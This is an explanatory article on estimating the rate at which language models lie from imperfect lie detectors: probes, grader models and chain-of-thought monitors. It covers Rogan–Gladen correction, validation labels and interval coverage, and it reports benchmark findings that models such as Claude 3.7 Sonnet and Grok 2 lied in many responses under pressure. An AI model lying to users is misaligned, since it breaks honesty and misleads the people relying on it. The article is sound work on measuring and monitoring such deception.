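# Estimating How Often Language Models Lie from an Imperfect Lie Detector

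## Why is the share of flagged responses not the share of lies?

A lie detector for a language model is any procedure that marks a response from the model as a lie or not. Researchers build these detectors to catch individual lies, but running one over many thousands of responses also gives the share of responses it flags. That share can be very different from the share of responses in which the model lied, because every real detector misses some lies and flags some honest responses. Where lying is rare, most of the flagged responses can be honest.

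Epidemiologists have the same problem with blood tests. They call the share of people who test positive the "apparent prevalence", to distinguish it from the share who have the disease. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) simulated a population in which 20% of people were ill, using a test that missed about 7% of the ill and wrongly flagged about 10% of the healthy. On average, 27% of people tested positive.

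### Lies, errors and detectors

A speaker lies by presenting as true something they believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, a language model lies when it presents as true a statement that it represents as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding exactly there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. For language models, false statements that aren't lies matter more. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date has made a sincere error, and if a lie detector flags the answer, that is a false positive.

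Philosophers disagree about whether a lie also requires an intention to deceive. The traditional definition requires one, as does *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Its test questions include a motive to mislead, but it does not check for that motive in each response. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) leaves intention out and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly concerned with strategic deception, a narrower category in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. It treats the search for knowing falsehoods as a partial workaround. This workaround is attractive for estimating a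 rate because it does not require judging intention, which nobody can observe directly.

We also cannot directly observe what the model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues ask a model about the same fact several times in neutral wording, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and then check whether the answer changes under pressure. This separates lies from errors only if the neutral answer shows what the model believes at the moment it makes the statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to accept the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. Role-play makes the model's beliefs even harder to identify, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist may take on the character's view of what is true.

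Detectors come in three kinds. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to predict whether the output is truthful or dishonest (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). A grader is a second language model that reads the first one's output and judges whether it lied. A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

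All three usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging a response. The reasoning monitor that Cooney and colleagues tested grades each response from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or more as a lie. For their probes, they chose the cut-off that flagged 1% of a set of ordinary responses. A lower cut-off catches more lies but also wrongly flags more honest responses, so the flag rate depends on this choice even when the model's behaviour does not change.

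### One detector and 100,000 responses

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and lies in 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a fairly good detector flags 800 of the lies and 1,980 of the 99,000 honest responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest responses | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

The prevalence of lying, π, is the share of responses that are actually lies, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The flag rate, q, is the share that the detector flags, here 2,780 in 100,000, or 2.78%. Using the flag rate as the prevalence would make lying seem almost three times as common as it is.

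Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row of the table. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of lies that the detector flags, 800 of 1,000 or 0.80. Machine-learning papers often call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity (Sp) is the share of honest responses that the detector does not flag, 97,020 of 99,000 or 0.98. The false positive rate (F) is the share of honest responses that it does flag, which is 1 − Sp, or 0.02.

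Precision is calculated down a column, as the share of flagged responses that are lies, here 800 of 2,780, or 29%. The detector wrongly flags only one honest response in fifty, but honest responses outnumber lies by so much that they make up roughly seven in ten flagged responses.

The flag rate follows from the two rows:

q = Se × π + F × (1 − π) = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0278

Lies contribute 0.8 percentage points to the share of flagged responses, and honest responses contribute 1.98. If the model stopped lying, the detector would still flag 2% of its responses.

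Now let the same detector meet a model that lies in 10% of its responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest responses | 1,800 | 88,200 | 90,000 |
| Total | 9,800 | 90,200 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is still 0.80 and specificity still 0.98, but precision has risen from 29% to 82%. Each column combines the two rows in proportion to their size, so any rate calculated within a column depends on the prevalence. The flag rate also understates the increase in lying, since it rose only about three and a half times while lying rose tenfold.

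Doctors call precision the positive predictive value. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, described a liver scan given to a group of patients, 75% of whom had an abnormality. 88% of the scan's abnormal results were correct. If only 25% of patients had the abnormality, 45% of the same scan's abnormal results would be correct.

This makes the precision figures in detector benchmarks hard to carry over to a deployed model. On a test set in which half the responses are lies, the invented detector would have a precision of 98%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that the builders of misuse-monitoring benchmarks set the prevalence far above anything in deployment, so precision, and any score that includes it, is of little use for judging deployed behaviour. Cooney and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and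 specificity. For the invented detector it is 0.89 in both tables, so a reader cannot work out from balanced accuracy alone how many of the flags to believe.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence. The medical primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable but adds that features of the population may shift them. If a model that lies more often also lies differently, the 0.80 in the top row of the table may no longer hold.

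### Rating the batch and judging the response

Computer scientists treat estimating how many responses are lies as a separate task from deciding which ones are. They call the estimation task quantification, or learning to quantify. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a quantification competition, reports that the obvious method, classifying every item and counting the positives, usually gives poor estimates.

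Even an accurate classifier can give a badly wrong count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes a hypothetical classifier that looks for solar panels in pictures of 1,000 rooftops, 100 of which have them. It detects 98% of the roofs with panels and wrongly reports panels on 3% of the others, so it counts 98 + 27 = 125. This count is 25% too high, although the classifier is right about 97% of the roofs. The invented lie detector is right about 97.8% of responses at the lower prevalence. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them, but its estimate of the rate of lying would be zero.

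Even a crude detector can be used to estimate the share of lies if its error rates are known. Suppose a detector catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of honest responses. If 1% of the 100,000 responses are lies, it flags about 30,300 responses, and only 2% of those are lies, so it is useless for picking out the lies. But if both error rates are known exactly, an expected count of 30,300 flags can only correspond to 1,000 lies. The Rogan–Gladen correction is the formula for this calculation. The method needs a much larger sample, because chance alone moves the count by about 145 flags in either direction, as much as a difference of nearly 500 lies would. With ten million responses, chance would shift the estimated rate by only about 0.05 of a percentage point.

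We can't estimate the number of lies from the better detector's flags alone, because we also need to know its false positive rate, F. Its 2,780 flags are consistent with 1,000 lies if F is 2%, about 2,250 if F is 1%, and none if F is 2.78%.

An imperfect detector's flag rate can match the true rate of lying by luck because, as *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out, misclassifications in opposite directions can cancel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, is therefore slightly too strong in holding that the share of responses a language-model judge marks as correct is an unbiased estimate only when the judge is perfect. In the second table above, the detector misses 2,000 lies and wrongly flags 1,800 honest responses, so its flag rate of 9.8% is close to the true 10%. This detector's errors cancel exactly only when one response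 in eleven is a lie. The flag rate overstates lying below that prevalence and understates it above. An analyst therefore can't rely on the cancellation without already knowing the rate being estimated.

Fiedler is still right that, in practice, evaluators commonly report a judge's raw output as if it were a direct measurement. Some now also publish a corrected estimate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, used a judge that flagged too many violations. It reports the uncorrected estimate as a main result and adds one that adjusts for the judge's errors.

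### A rate of what, among what?

The statement "the model lies 1% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies what is being counted. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a transcript as containing a knowing falsehood if the model believes at least one statement in its final response to be false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives a two-sentence example in which the writer calls the Colosseum an ancient amphitheatre, then falsely claims that their family owns a secret passage into it. The share of lies in this example is 100% if we count texts and 50% if we count claims.

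The gap between the rate of lying per response and the rate per claim grows with the length of the responses. Suppose each of the 100,000 responses contains ten claims, and each of the 1,000 lying responses contains one lie. The rate is then 1% per response and 0.1% per claim. If the responses are grouped into 20,000 conversations of five, the share of conversations containing a lie is 5% when every lying response falls in a different conversation, and 1% when the lying responses come five to a conversation. The model's behaviour towards its users might be quite different in those two cases, even though the rate per response is the same.

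Veterinary surveys routinely distinguish between such figures. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, for example, separates the share of herds with at least one infected animal from the share of animals infected within those herds.

The detector's error rates also depend on whether they are measured per claim or per response. Suppose a detector checks claims one at a time and wrongly flags one honest claim in 500. If its mistakes are independent, it wrongly flags at least one claim in about 2% of honest ten-claim responses. A researcher who applied the single-claim rate to whole responses would expect false flags in only 0.2% of them, about a tenth of the true rate.

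A rate also needs a stated population, the set of responses it describes. Ren and colleagues, testing the models of early 2025, reported lying in 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for Grok 2. Their 1,500 examples were designed to pressure the models to say something false, so the rates describe responses to that kind of pressure. Estimating how often the same models lied to people asking for recipes or help with code would require a sample of those conversations.

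Even for a fixed set of questions, the lying rate depends on the denominator. Ren and colleagues count evasive answers, and cases where the model showed no settled belief, as not lying, but keep them in the total. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples. No model in their comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so if we count only honest answers and lies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rises to at least 36%.

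## How is the flag rate corrected when the detector's error rates are known?

Once an analyst has decided what to count and in which population, the Rogan–Gladen correction calculates the rate of lying from the flag rate, the detector's sensitivity and its false positive rate. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The formula is exact only if the sensitivity and false positive rate are exactly right. In practice researchers have to estimate them, which matters a great deal when lying is rare. This section treats them as known because that makes the formula's behaviour easier to see.

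### Solving for the rate of lying

The correction starts from the equation for the flag rate:

q = Se × π + F × (1 − π)

The unknown π appears twice. Multiplying out the last term and collecting the two parts that contain π gives

q = F + (Se − F) × π

This is a straight line. A model that never lies has a flag rate of F, and one that always lies has a flag rate of Se. In between, each extra percentage point of lying raises the flag rate by Se − F points. For the invented detector in the running example that is 0.78 of a point, because the detector flags 80% of lies and would have flagged 2% of the honest responses they replace. Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by Se − F gives the correction:

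π = (q − F) / (Se − F)

With the flag rate of 2.78%, the estimate is (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%. For the model that lies more often, the estimate is (0.098 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.10.

Medical papers usually write the formula with specificity, as (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1), which is equivalent because F = 1 − Sp. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, so the corrected estimate was 2.4%.

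The formula has also come up in arguments about human lie detection. In a 1980s dispute over polygraph evidence, the psychologists David Raskin and John Kircher put the share of guilty people among suspects who volunteer for the test at 50% or 60%. Kaye (1987), in *The Validity of Tests*, explained how to estimate such a share from the proportion of people who fail, and traced the method to Steinhaus in Poland, who had proposed it for blood-group tests in paternity cases. David Lykken, who opposed Raskin and Kircher, had imagined a polygraph that correctly classifies about 80% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent, and a group of defendants of whom 80% are guilty. Out of 1,000 such defendants, 640 guilty and 40 innocent people would fail, a raw rate of 68%. The correction recovers the true share of guilty defendants, (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.80.

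Some researchers now use this correction on language models that act as classifiers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. With those error rates, the correction would change a raw share of 10% to about 8.1%.

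### A detector no better than chance

If a detector flags honest responses as often as lies, Se equals F and the formula's denominator is zero. No correction is possible in this case, because the flag rate is the same however often the model lies.

In an example of Lykken's, a drug test is right 95% of the time and 5.6% of the pilots tested use drugs. Barely half of the pilots it flags are users, and Lykken complained that this made the test little better than a coin toss. Kaye replied that a coin would do far worse, since only 5.6% of the pilots it flagged would be users. The test is also far better than a coin for estimating the share of pilots who use drugs. It flags 10% of them, and correcting for its error rates gives (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 5.6%. A coin flags 50% however many use drugs, so its flag rate can't be used to estimate that share.

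Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure counts as a test only if it does better than chance, but the formula also works for detectors that do worse. Edwards and colleagues checked it in their supplement for detectors that flag honest responses more often than lies, and it still returned the right prevalence. If a badly built probe flags 20% of lies and 60% of honest responses, and 10% of responses are lies, it flags 56% of the total. The formula then gives (0.56 − 0.60) / (0.20 − 0.60), which is 0.10 because the numerator and denominator are both negative and the signs cancel. The analyst has to know that the probe works backwards, because otherwise they would read the 56% as a sign of widespread lying.

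### Estimates below zero and above one

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the flag rate is below F. This happened to Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021) in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, which used data from 2,973 patients in North Carolina who had no symptoms of COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, 24 of them, or 0.81%, tested positive for antibodies. But the same test had been positive for 1.08% of blood samples taken before the pandemic, so the formula gives −0.28%. Rosin and colleagues reported 0%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 1%. Reporting only the zero would have been misleading, since the data were compatible with a true share above the raw 0.81%.

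A negative estimate can come from chance or from wrong error rates, and the sample size helps to tell which. Suppose the invented detector flags 1.85% of a model's responses, which gives a corrected rate of −0.19%. If the model never lied and the sample was 10,000 responses, the flag rate would typically differ from 2% by about 0.14 percentage points by chance, so 1.85% is unremarkable. With a million responses, it would typically differ by only 0.014 points. The observed gap of 0.15 points would be more than ten times that, and the analyst should conclude that the detector's false positive rate on these responses isn't 2%.

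For a detector that does better than chance, F therefore can't be above the long-run flag rate, and Se can't be below it. Edwards and colleagues advise researchers who try a range of plausible error rates to discard the combinations that the observed flag rate rules out. In the running example, a flag rate of 2.78% over 100,000 responses rules out a false positive rate of 4%, however rarely the model lies. This check requires no labelled responses from the target traffic, but it can't confirm that the error rates are right. A false positive rate of 1% also passes, and using it would more than double the estimate.

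The formula gives estimates above 100% when the flag rate is higher than the sensitivity. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (Haile and Kronthaler, 2025) describes a study of Swiss schoolchildren that used an antibody test with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99.2%. In June 2022, 94.5% of the children tested positive, so the formula gives an estimate of 100.5%. Chance can easily explain the excess if almost every child had antibodies. Lie detectors mostly have this problem on test sets built to provoke lying, where a detector that misses many lies can have a flag rate close to its sensitivity.

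Researchers usually truncate impossible estimates, replacing negative values with zero and values above one with one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero whenever the raw share of similar pairs is below 3.2%. Replacing a negative estimate with zero brings it closer to the truth, because the true rate can't be negative. But it also raises the average of many estimates, because the estimates that are too low no longer fully offset those that are too high.

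In *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to measure the effect in small samples. Each simulated sample tested 10 people from a population of 100 in which 10% were ill. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the truncated estimates averaged 11.4%. In a little under a quarter of these samples, nobody tests positive and the formula gives −5.9%. Raising those values to zero accounts for nearly all of the excess over the true 10%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, the average was 13.7%. When the samples had 50 people instead of 10, the averages fell to 10.1% and 10.4%.

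Rosin and colleagues also found that the truncated estimator overestimated prevalence when at most 5% of people had antibodies and the specificity was 0.95 or lower. Without truncation, the bias was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario they simulated.

This matters when someone averages over many models, topics or weeks. Suppose an evaluator uses the invented detector to test a large number of models that never lie, with 1,000 responses from each. About half of the corrected estimates will be negative. If the evaluator truncates these to zero, the average estimated rate of lying will be about 0.23%. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the negative values in the average and truncating only the final figure.

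Bayesian methods avoid negative estimates by allowing only rates between zero and one. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *Single test error adjustment*, a guide to its software for these corrections, describes a Bayesian model as more appropriate at low prevalence, though much slower to run. But when the true rate is zero, estimates that can't go below zero will still be too high on average.

### When the raw rate is too high and when it is too low

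The flag rate equals the rate of lying at exactly one point. Putting π in place of q in the equation of the line gives π = F + (Se − F) × π, and solving this for π gives

π = F / (F + 1 − Se)

This is where the figure of one response in eleven for the invented detector comes from: 0.02 / 0.22 is 9.1%.

At any prevalence other than this crossover, the error in the raw rate is the share of responses wrongly flagged minus the share that are missed lies, which Haile and Kronthaler write as (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se). When 1% of responses are lies, this is 1.98 − 0.20 points, so the flag rate is 1.78 points too high. When half are lies, it is 1 − 10 points, so the flag rate of 41% is 9 points too low. The Swiss antibody test has its crossover at about 12%, so the correction lowers the positive rate among the children tested in June 2020 from 4.0% to 3.4% and raises the November 2021 rate from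 48.5% to 51.2%.

Detectors raise false alarms, but a published flag rate is an upper bound on lying only at some cut-offs. The Bristol guide gives the example of a disease that affects 10% of people and a test with a sensitivity of 0.80. The expected share of positives is 12.5% at a specificity of 0.95 and 8.45% at 0.995, so raising specificity by 4.5 percentage points turns an overestimate into an underestimate. For a strict lie detector that flags half of all lies and one honest response in 1,000, the expected flag rate equals the lying rate when about 0.2% of responses are lies, and it is too low for any model that lies more often.

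Researchers often leave the raw rate uncorrected even when they know the error rates. Haile and Kronthaler reviewed 314 COVID-19 antibody studies published in 2022 and found that 77% made no correction. Of these, 122 reported both the sensitivity and the specificity of their test, so the reviewers could calculate the expected error. The error was within one percentage point in 60% of the 122 studies. The tests in the review were good, with a median specificity of 99.6%, but the expected errors still ranged from 12.2 points too low to 7.1 points too high.

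### How much precision the correction costs

The correction removes the bias in the flag rate but increases the effect of chance. If the n responses are independent, the sampling variance of the flag rate is q(1 − q)/n. Subtracting a known F doesn't change this. Dividing by Se − F, which is less than one for any imperfect detector, stretches every chance deviation by the same factor. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore

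q(1 − q) / (n × (Se − F)²)

Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. The following table gives the standard error for several detectors when the true rate of lying is 1%.

| Detector | Se | F | Standard error with 100,000 responses (percentage points) | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.1 point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.03 | 9,900 |
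| Strict | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 24,000 |
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 44,000 |
| Crude | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 2.3 million |
| Close to chance | 0.55 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 100 million |

With 100,000 responses, the detector in the running example gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87% to 1.13%. The crude detector's interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.95%, which hardly narrows down the answer. The formula still works in principle for a detector close to chance, but the estimate is useless at any realistic sample size.

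The strict detector gives a more precise estimate than the one in the running example, even though it misses half of the lies. When lying is rare, most of the random variation comes from false flags on honest responses, and the strict detector produces very few of them. Someone who wants to catch individual lies might prefer the more sensitive detector, but a stricter cut-off can be better for estimating the rate.

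The variance formula treats the responses as a sample from a much larger population. A company might instead run its detector on every response its model gave last week and want the rate for that week only. A perfect detector would then give the exact rate. Ge and colleagues showed that an imperfect one leaves some uncertainty, because the numbers of missed and wrongly flagged cases still vary by chance. In the running example, if the 100,000 screened responses are the whole population, the standard error falls only from 0.067 to 0.059 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the detector's mistakes.

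Independence is also a strong assumption. If lies or false flags cluster within conversations, 100,000 responses carry less information than the formula implies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers, with all of their pairs, to calculate confidence intervals. An evaluator could likewise resample whole conversations.

### Comparing two models

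People often want to know which of two models lies more, or whether a new version lies less than the old one. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, A and B, then F drops out when we subtract one flag rate from the other:

q(A) − q(B) = (Se − F) × (π(A) − π(B))

Suppose the invented detector flags 3% of model A's responses and 2.5% of model B's. The flag rates differ by 0.5 percentage points, so the lying rates differ by 0.5 / 0.78, or 0.64 points. The raw difference has the right sign and is only somewhat too small. A significance test for whether the two models differ gives the same result before and after the correction, because dividing by 0.78 scales the difference and its standard error equally.

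The ratio behaves quite differently, because each flag rate includes about 2 points of false positives that would be there even if neither model ever lied. (The false positives are very slightly below 2 points, since a few of the responses are lies.) Model A's flag rate is 1.2 times model B's, but the corrected rates of lying are 1.28% and 0.64%, so model A lies twice as often. Sensitivity cancels in the corrected ratio, (q(A) − F) / (q(B) − F), so correcting the ratio of flag rates requires only F.

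In the next table, only the false positive rate shared by the two models varies. The flag rates stay at 3% and 2.5%, and the sensitivity stays at 0.80.

| F | Lying, model A | Lying, model B | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.75% | 3.13% | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 2.53% | 1.90% | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 2.4% | 0.77% | 0.13% | 0.64 | 6.0 |

The difference barely changes, while the ratio goes from 1.2 to 6. Supporting a claim such as "the new model lies half as often" therefore requires knowing the false positive rate much more accurately than supporting a claim about percentage points does.

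Epidemiologists have run into the same problem with relative risks. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example in which an event happens to 10% of people exposed to a risk factor and 5% of the others. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed ratio is 1.46 instead of 2. False negatives alone would not change the ratio, because both groups would lose the same proportion of their cases. Martin, in *Example of Misclassification Bias*, shows that a ratio of 2 stays at 2 when the sensitivity is only 70%, as long as the specificity is 100%. He therefore recommends choosing cut-offs with very high specificity. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found in simulations that even a specificity of 0.99 can noticeably bias a related measure,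 the odds ratio, when the outcome is rare.

All of this assumes the detector has the same error rates on both models, and a small difference can be enough to reverse the conclusion. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of model A's honest responses but only 1.5% of model B's, flag rates of 3% and 2.5% correspond to lying rates of 1.28% and 1.27%. Almost all of the difference in flag rates then comes from the detector wrongly flagging model A's honest responses more often. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference between two proportions* reached a similar conclusion about medical screening, where unequal false positive rates were a main source of bias. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately, using error rates measured in that group. For lie detectors, that requires a separate set of labelled responses from each model.

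## How well must the error rates be known when lying is rare?

The Rogan–Gladen correction treats the detector's error rates as known, but *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) points out that they never are. An analyst estimates them by counting the detector's mistakes on a validation set, which is a set of responses with trusted labels. When lying is rare, the uncertainty about the false positive rate alone can be larger than the rate of lying.

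Suppose the validation responses come from the same population as the target traffic, so the measured error rates differ from the true ones only by chance. If the detector's error rates differ between the validation responses and the target traffic, that is a separate problem, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve it.

### A few false flags either way

Suppose an analyst validates the detector from the running example on 1,000 honest responses and 200 lies. The detector wrongly flags 2% of honest responses in the long run, so the analyst should expect about 20 false flags, though chance typically moves that count by four or five. If the analyst counts exactly 20, a flag rate of 2.78% gives the correct estimate of 1%. Counting 25 would raise F to 2.5% and lower the estimate to 0.36%, while counting 15 would raise the estimate to 1.63%.

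Errors in the sensitivity affect the estimated rate of lying much less. If the detector caught only 140 of the 200 validation lies instead of the expected 160, which is very unlikely, the analyst would put the sensitivity at 0.70, and the estimated rate would rise only to 1.15%.

The difference follows from the correction formula. If the analyst's figure for F is too high by a small amount e, the estimate comes out too low by about (1 − π) × e / (Se − F). If the figure for sensitivity is too high by e, the estimate is too low by only about π × e / (Se − F). When 1% of responses are lies, an error in F shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an error of the same size in sensitivity.

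Statisticians turn this into a standard error with the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the true values and adds up the variances from each source of chance error. With n responses from the traffic, m0 honest validation responses and m1 validation lies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × F(1 − F)/m0 + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m1 ] / (Se − F)²

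The part with n is the sampling error that remains even when the error rates are known. The part with m0 comes from estimating F on a limited number of honest responses, and the part with m1 comes from estimating sensitivity on a limited number of lies.

In the running example, with 100,000 responses from the traffic, the honest responses in the validation set account for 98% of the estimate's variance. The traffic contributes 1.4%, and the lies in the validation set contribute 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.11 percentage points, which runs from just below zero to 2.1%. With these labels, the analyst can't distinguish a model that lies in 1% of its responses from one that never lies.

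Scanning more traffic hardly narrows the interval. Even with unlimited traffic, its half-width (the distance from the estimate to either end) would still be 1.10 points. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about antibody surveys, where testing more people never shrinks the interval to zero because the uncertainty about the test remains.

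The next table gives the half-width for different amounts of traffic and different numbers of honest labels, with 200 validation lies throughout.

| Honest validation responses | 10,000 responses of traffic | 100,000 responses of traffic | Unlimited traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.18 points | 1.11 points | 1.10 points |
| 3,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 30,000 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
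| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A half-width of 0.2 points (a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%) requires about 30,000 honest labels, even with unlimited traffic and a perfectly known sensitivity. With 200 validation lies, the number rises to about 35,000, and with only 100,000 responses of traffic it rises to about 68,000.

A detector with fewer false positives needs far fewer labels. The strict detector from the earlier table catches half of all lies and flags one honest response in 1,000. If its sensitivity were well known, it would need about 3,800 labelled honest responses for the same half-width. This is another reason to prefer a strict cut-off when estimating a rate.

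Labelled lies become more useful as lying becomes more common. In the running example, with equal numbers of labelled lies and honest responses, the two groups contribute equally to the uncertainty when about 26% of responses are lies. Above that rate, labelling extra lies reduces the uncertainty more than labelling extra honest responses. A benchmark that provokes a model into lying half the time therefore needs quite a different validation set from a survey of ordinary conversations.

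Uncertainty about the error rates also matters much less when comparing two models, provided the detector has the same error rates on both. For the models with flag rates of 3% and 2.5%, the estimated lying rates differ by 0.64 points. If each model gave 100,000 responses, the interval for this difference has a half-width of only about 0.18 points, because an error in F hardly affects the difference. The analyst can be fairly sure that model A lies more than model B, even though each model's lying rate is uncertain by about a point.

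### When the validation set contains no false flags

The delta method works poorly when the validation set contains only a handful of false flags. The strict detector produces an average of one false flag per 1,000 honest responses, but 37% of validation sets with 1,000 honest responses contain none. The analyst then estimates F as zero, which makes F(1 − F) zero too. The term for the honest responses therefore disappears from the variance, as if the analyst knew for certain that the detector never flags an honest response.

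Suppose this happens when the true rate of lying is 1%. The strict detector flags about 599 of 100,000 responses, and it catches 100 of 200 validation lies. The estimate is 1.20%, with a delta-method interval from 1.01% to 1.39%. The interval looks very precise but narrowly misses the true rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% would also produce no false flags on 1,000 honest responses about one time in twenty, and correcting for that false positive rate would give an estimate of 0.6%.

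Lang and Reiczigel published a simple correction in 2014. Before applying the formula, the analyst adds one flagged and one unflagged response to each half of the validation set, and roughly two of each to the traffic. Zero false flags in 1,000 honest responses then becomes one in 1,002, so the honest responses contribute to the variance again. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, the interval becomes 0.59% to 1.44%, which contains the true rate. With 20 false flags in 1,000, the correction makes little difference.

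In a Bayesian approach to the same problem, the analyst starts with prior distributions for π, Se and F, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then updates all three together using the number of flags in the traffic, among the validation lies, and among the honest validation responses. The resulting distribution for π covers every combination of error rates compatible with the data, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of that distribution's probability.

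If the prior for F is uniform, meaning that every value between zero and one is equally likely, the mean of the updated distribution after no false flags in 1,000 is one in 1,002. Lang and Reiczigel's adjustment uses the same figure. Unlike their formula, the Bayesian model can also include other knowledge about the detector, but the answer can depend on that knowledge when labels are scarce.

Cai and colleagues propose a third method that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations. For each candidate prevalence, a program searches the plausible combinations of sensitivity, specificity and positive rate that would produce it. The program simulates the study many times under each combination and checks whether results as extreme as the real ones are reasonably common. The interval includes every prevalence for which at least one combination passes. Computing the interval took about half a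 minute on an ordinary computer.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of studies, a property called coverage. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) measured coverage by simulation in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. They drew 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes, simulated 1,000 data sets for each, and applied six kinds of interval to nearly a million of them.

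Lang and Reiczigel's interval and the Bayesian interval both came close to 95% coverage. Lang and Reiczigel's was slightly conservative, and the Bayesian one was slightly shorter. The other four fell well short, each reaching 95% coverage in fewer than a quarter of the combinations. Three of those four, the Clopper-Pearson, Blaker, and Sterne intervals, are respected methods for an ordinary proportion, but they treat the detector's error rates as known.

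The fourth was the Wald interval, which Rogan and Gladen had proposed. Flor and colleagues say it accounts for the error rates being estimated, and they attribute its poor result to its normal approximation. But it was much shorter than Lang and Reiczigel's interval, and with all three variance terms included, the two should have similar widths for most validation sets of the sizes simulated. Flor and colleagues may therefore have tested a version without the validation terms, so its poor result shouldn't count heavily against the delta method.

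Their simulation also provides little evidence about rare lying, because it drew the true prevalence evenly between 0% and 100%. Only about one combination in a hundred would have had a prevalence below 1%.

Cai and colleagues tested the harder case by fixing the prevalence at 1.2% and simulating surveys of 3,330 people. The simulated test had a sensitivity of 83% and had been checked on 371 people known to be negative. When the true specificity was 99.4% or 99.6%, the delta method's interval contained the true prevalence only about 89% of the time. The interval from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed counts, contained it 90% of the time. The exact method's coverage stayed at or above 95% at every specificity they tried.

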